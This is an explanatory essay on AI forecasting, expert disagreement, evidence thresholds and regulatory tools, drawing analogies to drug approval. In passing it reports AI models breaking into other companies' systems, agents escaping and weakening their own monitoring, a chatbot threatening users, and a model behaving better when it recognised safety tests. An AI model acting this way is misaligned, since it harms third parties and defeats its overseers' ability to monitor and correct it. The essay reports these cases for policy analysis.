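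General trends apply to newer systems more reliably than details do, but less reliably than the basic methods. Horizons, for example, kept growing exponentially, but faster than before. Some abilities also appear abruptly. Models became much better at adding large numbers once users told them to work step by step, and researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

Even professional evaluators struggle to keep up. A METR evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. In May 2026 METR warned that its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it had published no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. There may be no independent expert who has yet checked whether the latest model can do a particular task.

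### What experts expect

Forecasts depend on who answers and how the question is worded. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. They asked others when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the forecast reached 50% only in 2116. Since occupations are made up of tasks, most of that 69-year gap must come from the wording.

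Respondents to the same survey disagreed widely about how dangerous AI is. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, while the rest gave it a lower chance.

Bengio and colleagues report a pilot study on whether AI could speed up its own development. Participants estimated the probability that six years of progress, like that between 2018 and 2024, would soon take only two. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with good records of prediction. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% when they were asked to assume that AI systems already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Part of the disagreement therefore seems to have been about whether AI would soon become that good at research.

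### How past forecasts turned out

Experts have underestimated progress in mathematics. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, they expected models to score 55% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. By June 2026 the leading models scored about 87% on Tiers 1–3, which make up the main part of the benchmark and also include much harder problems. The experts' error looks larger than it was because the test was corrected after Epoch found faults in more than two-fifths of these problems too. But GPT-5.4 Pro had already scored 50% on the uncorrected version.

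Forecasts of time horizons have been both too high and too low. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of it being between 15 and 40. A few weeks later Claude Opus 4.6 was released with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra withdrew the prediction as much too low. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives the new guess of more than 100 hours.

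METR's figure of 27 hours in November was close to the original forecast and far below the revised one. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, had doubted that anyone could measure such long horizons, and METR used new tasks to get its figure, so the revised forecast could still be right for the old kind of task. But the evidence that prompted the revision was weak, because the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is compatible with either forecast.

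METR's staff did fairly well in an informal poll about what the horizon would be by the end of 2026. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that it would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. So far it has passed 16 hours but not 32. One result cannot show that they are good forecasters, but it suggests that experts can give useful probabilities about the near future, at least on the measures they work with every day.

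### Disagreements about facts, methods and values

In November 2026 two writers drew nearly opposite conclusions about the pace of AI progress. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their companies. Others had used benchmark scores to project the length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% success. Their projections were 33 times as long as the length OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relied on a METR study of Anthropic that found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. That put progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI takes over AI research.

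Much of this disagreement is about method. Naam compares the lengths of tasks, while METR's study compares rates of improvement. A company's horizon for real work could be 1/33 of the projected length and still double just as quickly. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than projected between June and October. That is a factual claim about the rate, which more data could settle, but four months at one company is a short record. METR's estimate is also imprecise, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

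Experts can also accept the same results and disagree about which one matters. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra on a test that puts models in unfamiliar, game-like environments. With ARC Prize's standard software, which carries forward notes the model saves, Astra scored 62.7%. With software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9%, the figure given in OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The lower score is better for comparing models under equal conditions, and the higher one for finding out what Astra can do with suitable support.

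Agreement among experts can be weaker evidence than it seems if they all rely on the same measurement. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox calls METR's chart a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report*, which Fox helped to write, and notes that other experts base their forecasts on it. If the chart is misleading, the experts who rely on it will tend to make the same mistakes.

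Other disputes would remain even if measurement were perfect. Suppose two experts agree that releasing a model carries a 1% chance of a serious attack on hospital computers, and that it would help thousands of hospitals find and repair flaws in their systems. If one favours release and the other opposes it, more tests won't resolve the dispute, because they disagree about how much risk to accept in return for the benefit, and for whom. Knowing how to train a neural network gives them no special authority on that question, though it does give them authority on the 1% estimate if their methods are sound.

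People often confuse these disagreements in public arguments. Someone who fears a rapid loss of human control may stress the top of METR's range, while someone who fears needless regulation may stress the bottom of the same estimate. Whether a threefold acceleration is likely enough to justify precautions is a separate question that depends on values as well as evidence.

### What insiders know and outsiders can check

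Outsiders usually see only what a developer decides to show them. Gioino quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI: "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models." Chan complains that developers run models internally with important safeguards off, and that published tests may not represent how the models are used. OpenAI and Anthropic have confirmed part of this. OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring used on public versions when they hacked three companies.

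Chan did not link the missing safeguards to any specific incident. A developer can have a good reason for turning safeguards off, since testers cannot find out what a model can do if filters block the attempt. Still, outsiders who knew only the public product would have misjudged the risk from the company's internal version.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR closer access, letting it examine evidence about how far AI was accelerating the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the removed information. METR was able to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

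Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. This is a plausible safety reason, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research might intensify the race between developers. But a company would also withhold such information to protect a trade secret, and a reader of the published version cannot tell which consideration decided a particular cut. Outsiders have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they cannot see. That is better than having only Anthropic's word, but it falls short of assurance, which others must be able to check.

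Seeing the evidence did not remove the uncertainty either. METR writes that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to put it together. After the Hugging Face attack, outside investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which Chan called "super, super unreliable" for this purpose.

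Money can also influence the tests themselves. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to problems that other developers cannot see. On the old version of Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 private problems, with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch withheld, the opposite of what we would expect if access had given OpenAI's models an unfair advantage. With so few problems the difference could be chance, but it is some evidence against such an advantage. Epoch could check this only because it had withheld some problems.

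### Do the companies' warnings serve the companies?

*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that leading developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on AI on 30 November, though developers might be expected to play down the dangers of their products. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators stationed inside the companies and government power to block training or release. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before each further step.

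David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. Sacks pointed out that audits and assessments are fixed costs. A large company with one family of models can absorb them, but a small firm that adapts many models for its customers may not be able to. A company's warnings about its own model can also be good publicity, because they make the model sound powerful.

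VandeHei and Allen report safety advocates' reply that small models can be dangerous too, particularly if anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. That answers the objection only for small models with dangerous abilities. A firm that adapts a model to sort invoices could reasonably be exempt.

The charge also fits some proposals better than others. An audit that costs the same for everyone favours large firms. A compulsory wait before using a new model to build its successor would hurt the leading companies most, because they have the most to gain from using their own models quickly. Government power to block training would mainly affect the few companies that train frontier models.

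Companies' actions are better evidence of sincerity than their statements, because actions require giving something up. Anthropic pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, soon after selling shares to the public. OpenAI paused training twice in three months after its agents escaped. These measures don't show that a company would accept a much longer delay while its rivals carried on, and Amodei argues that only a law could make every company comply.

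According to VandeHei and Allen, many staff below the leadership at Anthropic and OpenAI think the strongest models now in internal use are too dangerous to release, and some want to stop training new ones. Their view deserves weight because they have seen models that outside critics have not, and because they could lose their jobs if training stopped. However, nobody has published how many staff hold this view or what evidence they have.

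A warning can be true even if the company giving it has a commercial motive. If Anthropic benefits from a rule on audits, that is a reason to look for evidence from someone who doesn't. Hugging Face provided some when it disclosed the attack on its own systems, before OpenAI said that its models were responsible.

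## How much evidence is needed before acting

Governments have to make decisions about AI while experts still disagree and developers keep part of what they know to themselves. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the evidence dilemma: acting on thin evidence may entrench rules that don't work or do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

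Their report traces the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to information that only developers have. Disclosure laws can help only with the second problem.

Some governments decide which models to regulate by how much computing power was used to train them. This early kind of rule is already becoming outdated because it doesn't account for the gains from giving a model more computing power while it works out an answer.

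### Collingridge and the motor car

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution they would cause. Now the damage is easy to measure, but so much else depends on cars that change is difficult.

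An AI system can become hard to change or withdraw very soon after its release. A developer can alter or withdraw a model it keeps on its own servers, although this becomes more expensive as businesses come to rely on the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer alter or withdraw the copies that others have downloaded.

Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, add that he wanted societies to keep several technical options open so that they would not depend on any one. For AI, this advice favours offering a new model through the company's own service before releasing its weights, because only the first step is reversible. *Radical Optionality* similarly argues that, since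 nobody knows what advanced AI will be able to do, governments should build up their capacity to respond to many possible outcomes.

Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend on it without some idea of what might go wrong. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution, they could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. But people usually know something about what might go wrong. Croy points out that forecasting the effects of the electric car in 1990 was much easier than forecasting those of the first cars. With AI, people can say a good deal about what a model that finds security flaws might do, because they have decades of experience with attacks on computers, but they have no such experience with systems that might escape human control.

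### Two precautionary principles

The precautionary principle is an attempt to turn "better safe than sorry" into policy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two well-known versions. The weaker version comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The stronger version comes from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at Wingspread in Wisconsin. It calls for precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Applied to AI, the stronger version would require a developer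 to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance because every option carries risks. Releasing a model that can find flaws in hospital computers might help attackers, while withholding it might leave the flaws in place. A principle that forbids any step with a risk of harm forbids both. Sunstein thinks people find the principle useful only because they overlook some of the risks. They tend to notice losses more than missed benefits, and dangers that come easily to mind more than familiar ones. He still accepts that even a low probability of disaster can justify regulation, much as it can justify buying insurance.

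One reply, made in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011), is that the strong principle mainly shifts the burden of proof, requiring firms to research the risks of their products. This avoids paralysis, because a regulator can place the burden on firms without treating its own inaction as forbidden. But it works only if firms can meet the burden. A chemical company can test a solvent on animals, whereas no developer can yet prove that a frontier model will never cause a catastrophe. Demanding proof would therefore amount to a ban, and a lower standard brings back the question of how much evidence is enough.

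The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replies to the critics by narrowing the principle. His version uses the maximin rule, which tells people to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule this is far too cautious. If one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5, maximin picks the first, however unlikely the 5 may be. Gardiner would therefore use it only under four conditions:

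- nobody has reliable probabilities
- people care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees
- the other options could have unacceptable outcomes
- the threats are realistic

The first condition plausibly holds for the most extreme AI risks, since experts' estimates vary so widely. The second is harder to accept, because someone waiting for a new medicine may care a great deal about gains from AI above the minimum. Experts also disagree about whether loss of control is a realistic threat, so Gardiner's version helps identify the points in dispute about AI but doesn't settle them.

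Maximin has another problem when a safeguard may not work. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson about a dying lake. A chemical treatment might save the lake but would harm the animals that drink from it. The lake might also recover untreated, or die whatever anyone does. If losing the lake counts as a loss of 12 and the harm from the treatment as 5, the worst case is 17 with treatment, because the lake may die anyway, and 12 without it, so the maximin choice is to do nothing.

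Another rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option that could fall least far short of what would have been best in hindsight. Treating the lake could be up to 5 units worse than doing nothing, and doing nothing could be up to 7 units worse than treating it, so the choice under this rule is to treat it. Two reasonable ways of being cautious therefore lead to opposite choices about a remedy that nobody fully understands, and many AI safeguards are remedies of that kind.

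### When a rule pays for itself

Where people can put even rough numbers on a risk, they can calculate how likely a harm must be before a rule is worth its cost. Suppose the harm would cost 100, in any unit, and the rule costs 5 and would prevent half the harm. If the probability of the harm is p, the rule saves p × 0.5 × 100 on average. This exceeds 5 when p is above 10%. In general, acting pays when

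p > c / (eH)

where c is the cost of the rule, e is the share of the harm it prevents and H is the size of the harm.

Now suppose people understand AI so poorly that the rule would prevent only a fifth of the harm. The threshold becomes 5 / (0.2 × 100), or 25%. If the probability of harm is 15%, the original rule is worth having but this one is not.

Opacity therefore does not always strengthen the case for regulation. It may be a reason to think harm is more likely, which favours acting, but it can also make the available rules less effective. Which effect is larger depends on the rule. Opacity may greatly reduce the value of a rule that requires refusal training, but have much less effect on one that requires suppliers to screen DNA orders.

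Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, reject this kind of calculation for AI in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). An insurer can estimate the probability of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. AI catastrophes have no comparable past cases and no precise model, so estimates of their probability are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. They add that nobody can reliably measure the benefits lost to a restriction, and that restricting people's freedom because of a disputed belief does harm that is hard to quantify.

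The objection is a good reason to distrust a precise answer. It is a weaker reason to reject the threshold, because a government need only judge whether the probability is above or below 10%, and a rough estimate is sometimes enough for that. When credible estimates range from 0.1% to 50%, the calculation cannot settle whether to act. Narayanan and Kapoor would then choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever estimate is right.

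### Harm that cannot be undone, and the value of waiting

A harm that people cannot stop once it begins may cost much more in total. If it costs 100 a year for ten years, the total is 1,000, and the threshold falls from 10% to 1% for the original rule and from 25% to 2.5% for the weaker one.

The calculation so far also assumes that the government must decide now. If it can wait, it may learn whether the danger is real and avoid paying for a useless rule. In the earlier example, the harm of 100 has a probability of 15%, and the rule costs 5 and prevents half of the harm. We now also assume that a year's research would settle whether the danger is real, and that a rule adopted after that year would prevent half of whatever harm is still to come. The table gives the average gain from each choice, compared with never acting.

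| Choice | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Adopt a permanent rule now | 2.5 |
| Adopt a rule now, repeal it if there is no danger and recover 4 of the 5 | 5.9 |
| Wait for the research, with no harm during the year | 6.75 |
| Wait for the research, with half the harm falling during the year | 3 |
| Wait, learn nothing, with half the harm falling during the year | 0 |

Waiting a year is better than adopting the permanent rule if less than about 57% of the harm would occur during that year. If the government can easily repeal the rule, the threshold falls to about 11%. This supports Collingridge's advice, because a rule that is easy to correct is worth adopting on weaker evidence. It also gives some support to worries about entrenchment, since many laws are hard to repeal.

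The last row matters most for AI. Waiting helps only if someone uses the time to learn something that will still be true when the government acts. AI models are changing so quickly that the findings may be out of date by then.

### Demonstrated harm, or rules that produce evidence

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor make the case against acting early. They don't rule out precaution, but they think a restriction based on predicted harm needs a stronger justification than one based on demonstrated harm. They would require an even stronger one if the restriction falls on companies whose tools others might misuse, or if a government imposes it by emergency order.

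Their historical example is encryption. The US government feared that criminals would use it to hide their communications, so it restricted exports of encryption software and proposed that every product include a way in for the authorities. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible.

They also warn that early rules can lock in categories that soon stop making sense. A law might class all AI in insurance as high-risk, although insurers use it both to decide claims and to read scanned forms. They would rather invest in resilience, such as better security for hospitals and closer tracking of dangerous biological materials, which helps whether or not AI is behind an attack. But they concede that resilience needs many agencies to work together, and that the US government is not good at this. They also argue that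 restricting access to models would delay misuse only briefly, since openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. A few months could still be valuable if defenders used them to repair the flaws a new model can find.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a high standard of proof favours delay, because the existing evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure and that companies choose to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. By the formula for clean test records, nine successes rule out only failure rates above about 28%.

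Some critics compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which kept asking for further research while the harm continued. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who came to regret helping the company use this tactic, wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison shows that companies can abuse such a demand, but not that everyone who makes it is wrong. Tobacco companies were disputing strong evidence that smoking kills. By contrast, there was little direct evidence of catastrophic harm from AI in 2024, when California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill partly for lack of evidence. Encryption and tobacco are also hand-picked cases, and neither shows how often early warnings turn out to be right.

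Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They think weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules, such as requirements to register models, assess their risks and report incidents. They defend computing thresholds on the same grounds. A government that uses a crude threshold to ban models may ban harmless ones, but using it to decide who must register would at worst create some unnecessary paperwork.

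Companies have reasons not to produce this evidence voluntarily. Lawyers sometimes advise them not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the document against them in court. A duty to keep such records would change that incentive, though it could not ensure that they looked hard for problems.

Process rules have a threshold too. Suppose a reporting rule costing 1 would reveal for certain, before any harm occurred, whether the danger in the example was real, so the government could adopt the main rule only if it was needed. Reporting would then be worth its cost at any probability between about 2% and 80%. Below 2% the danger is too unlikely to investigate, and above 80% the government might as well adopt the main rule at once. Real reports are less conclusive, so the true range would be narrower. Even so, the probability of danger needed to justify a reporting rule is much lower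 than the 10% needed to justify the main rule.

The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, for proposing that governments meet a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting policies that are hard to reverse. They also complain that the article did not disclose the industry ties of five of the 17. All 17, including Narayanan, have since called on governments to require more disclosure of safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor also support "evidence-seeking policies". The two sides still disagree, mostly about restrictions on what companies may build or release.

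How much evidence is needed depends heavily on what counts as a demonstration. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends basing security policy on what models have been shown to be able to do, without waiting for widespread use, while considering the practical obstacles an attacker would face. This is a sensible middle course for dangers that testers can examine safely. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, they showed that they could break into another company's systems, and the damage was limited. If a government waited for a demonstration of actual harm from biological weapons, that harm might be an epidemic.

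### Who decides how much evidence is enough?

All these thresholds depend on how bad people think each kind of mistake would be. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this is also true in science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

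Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. He thought they should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. The same finding may matter to people with different things at stake, so no single standard of proof could suit them all. In the example, evaluators would report a 15% chance of harm. A government that expected its rule to prevent half the harm would act, while one that expected it to prevent a fifth would not.

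Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 15% has accepted the hypothesis that 15% is the right figure, and so must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey replied that a person can have a degree of belief without accepting a hypothesis about it. Even if Jeffrey is right, someone still has to produce the evidence behind the probability.

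In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas discussed studies of whether dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about how many showed tumours. Counting the borderline cases as tumours raises the risk of a false alarm, while leaving them out raises the risk of missing a real danger. This choice affects the data before anyone calculates a probability.

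AI evaluators face similar choices, such as whether to count gibberish as a failure and how long to keep attacking a model before calling it secure. These choices affect the estimated probability that a government compares with its threshold for acting.

In later work, Douglas argues that values can help decide how much evidence is enough but should not be treated as evidence themselves. An evaluator may demand stronger proof of safety because a failure could kill people, but a developer's wish to release a model is not evidence that it is safe. Some critics of precaution worry that scientists who give extra weight to signs of danger will end up with a distorted picture of the world. One answer is to estimate the danger as accurately as possible and be cautious when setting the threshold for action.

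Evaluators can partly meet Jeffrey's ideal by publishing their results under several definitions of failure and explaining how they handled doubtful cases. But a full evaluation involves too many choices to treat them all this way, and most readers could not judge which ones mattered. Evaluators' technical knowledge also cannot settle how many false alarms a society should accept to avoid one missed danger.

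## What rules can require when a technology is not understood

When a government decides to act on an AI risk, it helps to sort the possible rules for developers by what an inspector would have to find out, because a rule that nobody can check tends to produce only paperwork. Some rules work only if somebody can explain why a model behaves as it does. Others need only a record of what the model has done, and officials can enforce a few without either.

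### Explanations on demand

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, called for AI systems to be explainable. He thought people should be able to ask why a system had given one answer rather than another, for example when a court used AI to help decide on bail. TIME reported that week that many researchers doubted whether developers had the tools to do this. Tools for explaining simpler systems existed, but they often gave conflicting explanations. One might attribute a rejected loan application to the applicant's credit rating, and another to income.

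These tools failed on large language models, and asking the models to explain themselves worked no better. Researchers told two models that a Christian and a Muslim had both fled the scene of a bombing, and asked who had probably planted the bomb. The models tended to answer "Muslim", and their explanations left out the stereotype that had influenced their answers. An official who read such an explanation could not tell that it was incomplete. A company could therefore comply with a duty to explain by having its model write something plausible.

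Sara Hooker, who ran the research lab of the AI company Cohere, expected that a general requirement would either stifle innovation or go unenforced. Schumer hoped for legislation within months, but Congress has not passed such a requirement.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act sets a lower standard, letting people affected by certain high-risk decisions ask for a clear account of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank that refused someone credit might reply that a program scored the application, that missed payments lowered the score most, and that an employee confirmed the refusal. An inspector could compare much of this with the bank's records. The reply would not explain why the program gave missed payments so much weight, but it might be enough for the applicant to contest the decision.

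### Proof, tests and disclosure

A rule could instead require developers to prove that a model is safe before they release it. An inspector would then have to check a claim about every possible input. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard that is even for a trivial property. Proving that a language model will begin a sentence with a capital letter, whatever the input, is an NP-complete problem, one of a class for which computer scientists have no efficient general method. If the law demanded proof that nobody could supply, officials would be tempted to accept extensive test results instead.

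New York's legislature passed a softer version in June 2025. The bill, the RAISE Act, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An inspector would have had to judge what was unreasonable without any agreed way to measure the risk. Legislators and the governor later replaced this ban with duties to disclose and report.

Duties to test and disclose are easier to enforce, because an inspector can check whether the tests took place and whether the company followed its own policy. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. Because each company writes its own framework, it can comply easily by committing to little. The law also lets companies remove trade secrets and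 security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

### Reports and lawsuits after the event

Rules can require developers to report incidents they can't explain, because developers can often establish what happened without knowing why. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the break-in to Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI's models, which hurt nobody, would not count as a loss of control.

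SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could not explain why two of its agents weakened their monitoring, and whether they meet this definition depends partly on the reason. It can therefore be unclear whether a company has to report behaviour it cannot explain. Regulators also cannot count incidents that companies miss or hide, so a rise in reports may mean that models are behaving worse or only that companies are looking harder.

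Liability makes a company pay for harm it has caused. Courts usually ask whether the company took reasonable care against dangers it could foresee. In 1856 an English court found a water company not liable when a fire plug damaged by an exceptional frost flooded a house, because the plug had worked for 25 years and nobody could have expected such weather. AI developers have said publicly that their models sometimes behave in ways they cannot predict. They can therefore foresee that something will go wrong, even if they cannot foresee what, though a developer might still argue that a particular bizarre failure was unforeseeable.

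Opacity also makes it hard for an injured person to prove what went wrong. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold from 9 December 2026, a court must presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that one is likely. The company can then try to rebut that presumption.

Even a generous liability rule gives weak protection against the largest harms. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion of damage. The average loss to society is $1 billion, but the company's average loss is only $100 million because it cannot lose more than it has. A $500 million safeguard that removed the risk would benefit society, but the company would save money on average by not adopting it.

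### Limits and the power to stop

Some rules restrict what companies do with AI, regardless of how the model works. The EU AI Act bans employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. To enforce the ban, an inspector only needs to find out whether an employer uses such a system. This is harder to find out when a manager can infer employees' emotions by showing a general-purpose chatbot a video of a meeting.

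Computing power is another quantity that officials can check, using records of chips and electricity. Under a common rule of thumb, the number of calculations in training is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of word fragments in the training text. For a model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion fragments, this gives

6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole European market, if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The threshold in California's SB 53 is 10^26. The example model would face the stricter European duties but would not be covered by SB 53. If better methods let the developer build an equally capable model with a tenth of the calculations, that model would fall just below the European threshold too. The European Commission could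 still designate it as posing systemic risk, but would need other evidence. Both laws use the number of training calculations to decide who has extra duties, and neither limits that number.

Officials need even less understanding to halt the use of an AI system. If an agent escapes its test environment, they can order the company to stop using it before anyone knows why it escaped. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine the company if it refuses. A power to halt is useless if officials learn of the danger too late or if the developer has already published the weights.

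Bans on particular uses and powers to order a halt do not require anyone to predict what a model will do, so they are exceptions to the claim, made in the argument from opacity, that safeguards need such prediction. But officials still have to see what companies are doing and be willing to act before they have an explanation.

### How regulators approve drugs that nobody can fully explain

Medicine is the most encouraging precedent for regulating a technology that is not fully understood. Since 1962, American law has required drug companies to show through well-controlled studies that their products work, but not to explain how. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved lithium to treat mania in 1970, and scientists still do not know exactly how it steadies mood.

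The usual method is the randomised trial. Researchers divide patients at random between the new drug and a placebo, so the two groups should be alike on average in every other respect, including ones nobody has thought of. Suppose each group has 1,500 patients, and 150 people on the placebo have a stroke compared with 100 on the drug. If the drug did nothing, a difference this large would appear in only about one trial in 1,000. The researchers can therefore conclude that the drug prevents strokes without knowing how it works.

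A trial in which 1,500 people take a drug is, like safety tests of AI models, too small to reveal rare harms. A side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 would probably not appear in the trial, but it would affect about 100 people once a million were taking the drug. Regulators therefore collect reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers after approving a drug, and can add warnings or take it off the market.

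These reports are good at revealing unusual harms but often miss an increase in common ones. More than 80 million people had taken the painkiller Vioxx by 2004, when its maker, Merck, withdrew it because a trial had shown that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A doctor whose patient had a heart attack had little reason to blame a painkiller, since many people have heart attacks anyway. Reports of AI incidents have the same weakness. They would probably reveal an agent that broke into another company's network, but not a chatbot that made ordinary fraud 10% more common.

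### What carries over to AI, and what does not

AI developers could copy much of this. They could monitor a random half of their agents more strictly and compare the number of incidents in each half. They could also widen access in stages, as drug companies do when they move from a few dozen volunteers to several thousand patients. The FDA has authority over an experimental drug before a company first gives it to a person, and the agency can stop a trial that looks dangerous. AI laws, by contrast, focus on released models, although the models that hacked other companies in 2026 did so during internal tests.

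The comparison works best for AI with a single purpose. Software that looks for tumours in scans has a defined use and a measurable error rate, and the FDA already reviews such products as medical devices. Manufacturers can ask the FDA to approve specified future changes in advance, so that those changes don't each need a new review.

General-purpose models are much harder to fit into this system. Lithium and aspirin have not changed since their trials, but AI developers change their models, filters and system prompts, and customers add their own tools. If every change required a new trial, developers would struggle to fix faults quickly, but if no change did, the product in use would soon differ from the one that was approved.

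Drug regulators also approve a product for a particular condition, dose and group of patients. Doctors may prescribe it for something else, but they still know the drug and the dose. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses, and a trial of its advice on warfarin would not show how it behaves with access to a company's bank account.

A drug's chemistry is the same whether or not it is being tested. Patients know that they are in a trial, which is why researchers try to hide from them whether they are getting the drug or a placebo. Unlike a drug, an AI model may itself behave differently because it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised its safety tests, and Anthropic's experiments suggest that this recognition made it behave better in some of them.

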